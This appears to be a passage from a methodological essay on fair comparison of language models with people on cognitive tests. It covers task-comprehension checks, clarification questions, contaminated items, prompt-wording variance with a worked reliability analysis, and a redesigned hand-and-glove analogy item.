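Models need such checks too. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, subjects see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results that its memory had a limit similar to people's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that weak models, despite detailed instructions and demonstrations, made the errors expected if they were counting back a different number of places. GPT-3.5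 tended to start on the right task and drift to another as its errors built up. A check before the first item might therefore detect the weak models' misunderstanding but miss GPT-3.5's later drift.

Another method is to analyse only subjects who pass an easy version of the task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested how models read sentences while also doing arithmetic. It included only models that got at least 80% of the simplest sums and at least 70% of a set of implausible sentences right. Hou and colleagues separately analysed models that had reached a minimum level on each task. This removed the models' overall deficit on one memory test but left several other differences from people.

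A threshold can also exclude subjects who lack the ability that the test is meant to measure. A check should therefore cover the rules, such as which letter to compare with, without requiring that ability.

### Permission to ask for clarification

Letting subjects ask what a question means may improve a test, but models use the opportunity very unevenly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often settle on one reading of an unclear question. Models prompted to seek clarification either did so every time or asked questions too vague to help. *LHAW* (2026) found that, in trials where a model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time.

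Giving models credit for asking questions can also distort scores. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on pictures and instructions with a hidden problem, such as missing information. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, almost never succeeded until it was allowed to ask questions, which raised its accuracy to 80%. It asked in 91% of cases, and 88% of its questions were relevant. Since 0.91 × 0.88 is 0.80, nearly all of its score seems to come from credit for the questions themselves. OpenAI's o3 asked far better questions, but in only 14% of cases, and its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

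A fair version of the test would include clear items, on which asking a question earns no credit, so that a model could not succeed by asking about everything. It would also let people ask questions, and the tester would answer people and models from the same script.

### New items, human baselines and full records

New items reduce the chance that a model has seen the answer, but changing a word or two is not enough. Ivanova gives the example of a well-known set of pronoun puzzles. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too small", and the model has to say which object "it" refers to. Replacing "small" with "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020, models got over 90% of these puzzles right.

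Yanai Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only "because it's too small". Nobody could work out the answer from that fragment, yet models still did better than chance, so the items contained unintended clues. The team also proposed giving credit only when a model solved both versions of a puzzle. Scores fell considerably under these stricter controls.

Testers can also ask models whether they recognise a study. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments in CogGym. Its recall of titles was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's. Asking is only a partial check, because a model could have learned an experiment's results without learning its title.

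New items need a human baseline because a rewritten puzzle may be harder or less clear than the original. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers publish people's results and any differences between the human and AI tests. Lin also recommends archiving the exact prompts, raw outputs, settings, model version and date. Testers can release the prompt, harness and sample items but keep the scored items private so that later models don't train on them.

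### Separating ability from wording

Even a carefully written prompt is only one of many possible wordings. Lin cites a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A tester who uses several wordings can divide each score into parts:

score = overall mean + model + wording + interaction

The model term is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall mean. The wording term is how much easier or harder a wording is for all the models. The interaction is what remains, which is how much a wording helps or hurts a particular model. Suppose two models take a test under three wordings:

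| | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 65 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Mean | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70 | 70 |

Both models average 70, so their model terms are zero. The first wording is slightly easier, with scores averaging 2.5 points above the overall mean. On that wording, model A's score of 80 is 70 + 0 + 2.5 + 7.5, and model B's 65 is 70 + 0 + 2.5 − 7.5. The interaction, which is the last term in each sum, accounts for 90% of the variation in the table, and the wording accounts for the other 10%.

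A tester who used only the first wording would report that A leads by 15 points, and one who used only the second would report that B leads by 15. Giving both models the same prompt does not solve this, because the wording affects each model differently. If wordings differed only in difficulty, both models' scores would rise and fall together, and any shared prompt would rank them correctly. Each model also needs several runs per wording, because otherwise chance variation can be mistaken for an interaction between model and wording.

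Such reversals happen in practice. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search, and found that choosing among about 40 prompts per task could put any of them in first place. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording a prompt changed models' ranks in 43.3% of comparisons on a question-answering task but in none on a dialogue task. Some of this variation may come from rigid scoring, as *Flaw or Artifact?* argued.

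Averaging over more wordings reduces the problem. If M is the variance from stable differences between models and E is the variance from interaction and chance under one wording, the reliability of an average over k wordings is

M / (M + E/k)

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) measured models' stated preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats. These included a choice between two outcomes and a request for an exchange rate between them. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was consistent across formats. The other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome.

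With five formats, the reliability was 0.348, which implies that E was about 9.4 times M. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for human tests, would take about 38 formats. A test of ordinary rewordings may need many fewer, because these formats differed far more than paraphrases do. Hung also had to exclude three of his eight models from the main analysis because they gave too few usable answers.

Adding more test items is not a substitute for varying the wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) analysed a measure taken from models' internal activity. Its reliability was 0.018, and would have risen to only 0.021 with unlimited extra items but to 0.541 with unlimited extra wordings.

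Prompts do not always have a large effect. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that three prompting methods, including their interactions with the models, contributed little compared with other sources of variation. The same analysis works for harnesses if it includes enough models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.251 from five models, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to tell whether reliability is low or high.

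The table can also include a row for people tested with the same wordings. If a wording helps people and hurts a model, part of the gap between them comes from the wording. A gap that stays about the same under every wording is better evidence of a difference in ability.

### One item from instruction to scoring key

The analogy about hands and gloves shows how these techniques fit together. The version below is invented, and only a trial with people and models would show whether it works.

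| Part | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Complete the analogy with the best word. | Work out how the first two things are related. Choose the option that is related to the third thing in the same way. Spelling does not matter. |
| Materials | Hand is to glove as foot is to ... | Three items: hand is to glove, hand is to finger, and hand is to arm, as foot is to ... |
| Response format | A blank | Toe, sock, leg or floor, in varying order |
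| Procedure | Not specified | A solved example, a check on the rules, one question to the tester, and three wordings |
| Scoring key | "Shoe" | "Sock", "toe" and "leg", with one point for getting all three right |

The test is meant to measure the ability to find a relation and apply it to something new. The instructions rule out relations based on spelling but do not name the correct relation, because finding it is the task. The solved example is "bird is to nest as bee is to hive", explained as each animal living there. The scored items are about clothes and bodies, so the example gives no hint about them.

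To check that subjects understand the rules, the tester asks whether "both words have four letters" would be a good reason for an answer. Subjects who say yes read the instructions again. Each subject may then ask one question. If asked, the tester confirms that the options can repeat, but tells subjects to work out for themselves which relation to use.

All three items offer the same options, so a subject who picks "sock" because it goes with "foot" gets one right and earns no point. Someone guessing at random would get all three right about once in 64 attempts. Other items appear between the three, which makes it harder to find the last answer by elimination.

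The alternative wordings could be "A glove goes with a hand as a ... goes with a foot" and "hand : glove :: foot : ?" The tester gives the original wording and both alternatives to people and models. People remember earlier items, so the harness lets the models keep their earlier answers and reasoning. People click on an option, and models write it on the last line of the reply, where "a sock" counts as "sock".

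If people in a pilot choose "floor" and give a good reason, the tester changes the options for everyone. A real test would need many new sets of this kind, because hands and gloves are too familiar. The report would give each group's score under each wording, along with the full prompt and harness.

The redesign removes the choice between "shoe" and "sock", but it also changes what the item measures, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A tester who wants to measure whether a model can produce the answer should keep the blank and accept both words.

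### The costs of explicit framing

Longer instructions can give away the answer. If the redesigned item told subjects to look for something that covers a foot, it would test vocabulary. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classified between 16% and more than half of the questions in several popular test sets as underspecified. Models did better when the researchers filled in the missing details without changing the expected answers. The researchers treat the improvement as an upper bound because some of it could come from added details that point to the expected answer.

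Extra detail can also change the behaviour under study. Lin describes an experiment in which models simulated shoppers. When a product's price rose from $5 to $8, the models seemed to assume that competitors' prices had changed too, and at first became more willing to buy as the price went up. Stating the competitors' prices would correct this assumption but would also draw attention to something a shopper might ignore. Lin warns that a prompt that specifies too much may measure how well a model follows instructions.

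The same instruction can affect people and models differently. "Answer as quickly as you can" makes a person hurry, but a model may just write less. A species-fair comparison may therefore need different wording for each group, and the tester then has to show that both versions serve the same purpose. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) instructed models to answer a questionnaire from their "usual stable tendencies", and to write "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. This is more sensible than requiring a model to answer questions about its behaviour at parties. But if a model skips such items, its extraversion score is based on different questions from a person's, and the tester would have to check measurement invariance again.

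AI-specific tests avoid this problem by giving up the human comparison. A score for "response-organization tendency" could rank chatbots, but there is no human average to compare it with and no decades of research on what it predicts. Researchers would have to collect that evidence, and Lin points out that the evidence may no longer hold once a company updates the model.
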